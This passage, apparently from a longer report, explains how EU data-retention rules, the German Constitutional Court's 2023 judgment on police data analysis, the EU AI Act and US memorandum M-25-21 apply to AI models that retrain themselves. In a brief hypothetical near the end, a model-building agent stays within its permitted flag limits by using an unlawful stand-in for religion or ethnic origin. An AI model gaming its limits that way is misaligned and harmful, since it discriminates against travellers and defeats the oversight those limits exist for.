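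The rules on keeping data make it harder to audit a model. After six months, a unit may keep a passenger's record only if there is objective evidence of a connection with terrorism or serious crime. It may keep the logs of its own processing for five years. Suppose the nurse's case took place in the EU, and the model had learned from the previous six months of bookings. By the time a judge heard the case, the unit would have had to delete nearly all of those bookings, and nobody could retrain the model to find out what caused the flag. The unit would have to rely on a saved copy of the model, its logs and whatever tests it ran at the time. Deleting the bookings protects the privacy of millions of innocent travellers, but it makes good records from the day of the model's release more important.

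### Police data in Hesse and Hamburg

Germany's highest court dealt with self-learning systems in police work eight months after the EU ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and search them for connections between people, places and events. Hesse had bought a platform for this from the American company Palantir in 2017. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had not yet used its law.

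Hesse's officials insisted at the hearing that they used no artificial intelligence, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the complaint. But the judges were reviewing what the law allowed. *Artificial intelligence in court*, from the German research institute bidt, explains that Hesse had worded its law broadly enough to permit AI, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police might use it.

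According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the police interfere with the rights of everyone whose data they analyse with such software. How serious this is depends on which data they use and what the software may do with them. Looking up a name in several databases is a relatively mild interference. It is much more serious to search for statistical patterns without a suspect, or to have a machine rate how dangerous a person is.

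The judges considered self-learning systems especially intrusive. Such a system can refine the profiles that police officers use, create new ones and combine them in later steps. As it learns, it can move so far from what its programmers wrote that the state can no longer supervise it. The judges also mentioned discrimination, and the risk that a private supplier or a foreign state could secretly manipulate the software or gain access to the data.

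They did not ban such systems from police work altogether. What the police may use depends on how much they already know:

| Situation | Self-learning systems |
|---|---|
| Specific facts point to a danger to life, liberty, the security of the state or something equally important | Possible, with special procedural safeguards |
| The police are looking for possible future crimes, without such facts | The law must explicitly exclude them |

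The German court allows self-learning software, if at all, only where the police already have a lead pointing to an identifiable danger. For example, they may learn that two known men are planning to attack a railway station within weeks. That danger is identifiable because the police know the kind of event, roughly when it may happen and who is involved. They have no such lead when they search millions of police records for anyone who resembles past attackers. Systems that look for unknown threats among the whole population, as DARPA wanted to do in 2001, would not meet the court's condition.

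The exclusion of self-learning functions has to be in the law itself, so a police promise that they have switched them off is not enough. Police authorities may work out technical details, but they have to put their criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. The judges reasoned that people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so courts get few chances to correct a vague law. For more complex software, legislators may also have to provide for state monitoring of its performance over time.

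The designer of a self-learning system would most want to know which procedural safeguards would be enough. The judges did not say, because the complainants had not argued that point in sufficient detail.

Hamburg's provision on preventing crime became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under strict temporary conditions, and it amended the law that summer. Bavaria adopted similar powers in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg in 2025. Opponents challenged Bavaria's law in the Constitutional Court in July 2025. If a state wants to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, its law needs the explicit exclusion, whichever company's software the police use.

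### The EU AI Act

The two judgments cover air passengers and German police databases. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, is broader. It puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists in an annex. The list includes systems that profile people in criminal investigations or assess the security risk of someone who wants to enter the EU. It would not normally include a company's detector for stolen passwords.

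Several of the Act's articles bear directly on models that change:

- **Logging (Article 12).** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and notice substantial changes. The Act generally requires suppliers and users to keep the logs for at least six months.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not prevent it.
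- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a system continues to learn in use, its developer must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The patrols that generate crime records only where a program sends them are an example. The same article requires protection against data poisoning.
- **Changes fixed in advance (Article 43).** A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the supplier determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents.

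The last of these resembles the change control plans for medical devices. The FDA reviews a medical plan before the maker may use it, but the Act lets suppliers of most of the listed systems assess themselves. A border agency's supplier could decide, without any outside body's prior agreement, that weekly retraining within certain limits was a pre-determined change.

The rule on feedback loops is also general and doesn't specify how many unflagged cases a police force should check at random or how much bias is acceptable. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The nurse complained after four months, so her log would still have existed, but someone who sued after a year might find that the log had been deleted.

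None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses in the annex. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

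The Act as adopted in 2024 covers systems already in use before its rules start only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a model retrains itself every week, the new weights would probably not count as a significant design change. But over two years, a model-building agent could replace every input and the learning method in small steps, and it would be hard to say which step was significant.

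Since February 2025, the law has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore run a self-updating model outside the Act's rules, but those rules would apply if it lent the model to the police for ordinary investigations. The service must still follow its national constitution and human rights law, but it has none of the Act's specific duties on logs or feedback loops.

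### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement.

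An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train the people who operate it, and monitor it once it is in use. It must also provide human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. Under the memorandum, agencies had a year to meet these requirements and had to stop using any system that didn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously obstruct the agency's work.

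The memorandum deals with changing models mainly by requiring agencies to monitor for harm that results from changes to the system or its data after deployment. It does not prohibit a model from retraining itself, and it sets no threshold at which a changed model must be retested before release. Suppose a customs agency tests version 1 in January, and by October the system has replaced it with version 40. If the agency monitors only false alarms, it may appear to comply while the model misses more and more smugglers.

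M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of military forces. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for these in October 2024. It prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for other uses, such as labelling a person a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty or right to enter the country. The practices included realistic testing, training people not to rely too heavily on AI, human oversight and regular monitoring. Like M-25-21, the framework had no special rule for approving models that rebuild themselves.

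The framework is a weaker guarantee than a statute because a president can replace it, or the Biden executive order that called for it, without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of policies adopted under that order. Agencies can also keep details of their national security systems secret. A European court can strike down a law that permits too much, as the German judges did. A US traveller challenging a self-updating model would need another legal basis, such as the constitutional right to due process, because a White House memorandum doesn't normally give individuals a right to sue.

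### Which model do the rules apply to?

All of these rules depend on an official being able to identify a model and say what it does. If a system replaces its model every week, an approval could cover one version, the procedure that produces the versions, or a range of permitted results. Which of these it covers can determine whether an update is legal.

Suppose a supplier describes weekly retraining in its AI Act documentation and promises that the false-alarm rate will stay below 0.1%. From December 2027, an update within those limits would not require a new assessment. But a passenger information unit that deployed the update without anyone reviewing the new criteria and weights would violate the 2022 ruling.

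A model-building agent is harder still to fit into these rules. A supplier can describe retraining in advance, because the inputs and method stay the same, but it can't list the inputs that an agent will invent next year. The supplier could set limits on the results instead, such as a maximum number of flags, but the agent might stay within those limits by using an unlawful stand-in for religion or ethnic origin. Somebody would have to check each new input for such stand-ins.

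Legal cases also last much longer than models. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit over the no-fly list took eight years, and a system that updates every week would go through more than 400 versions in that time. Under the EU ruling, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program behind the decision. If the agency had overwritten the version that assessed the claimant, it could show the judge only a later one.
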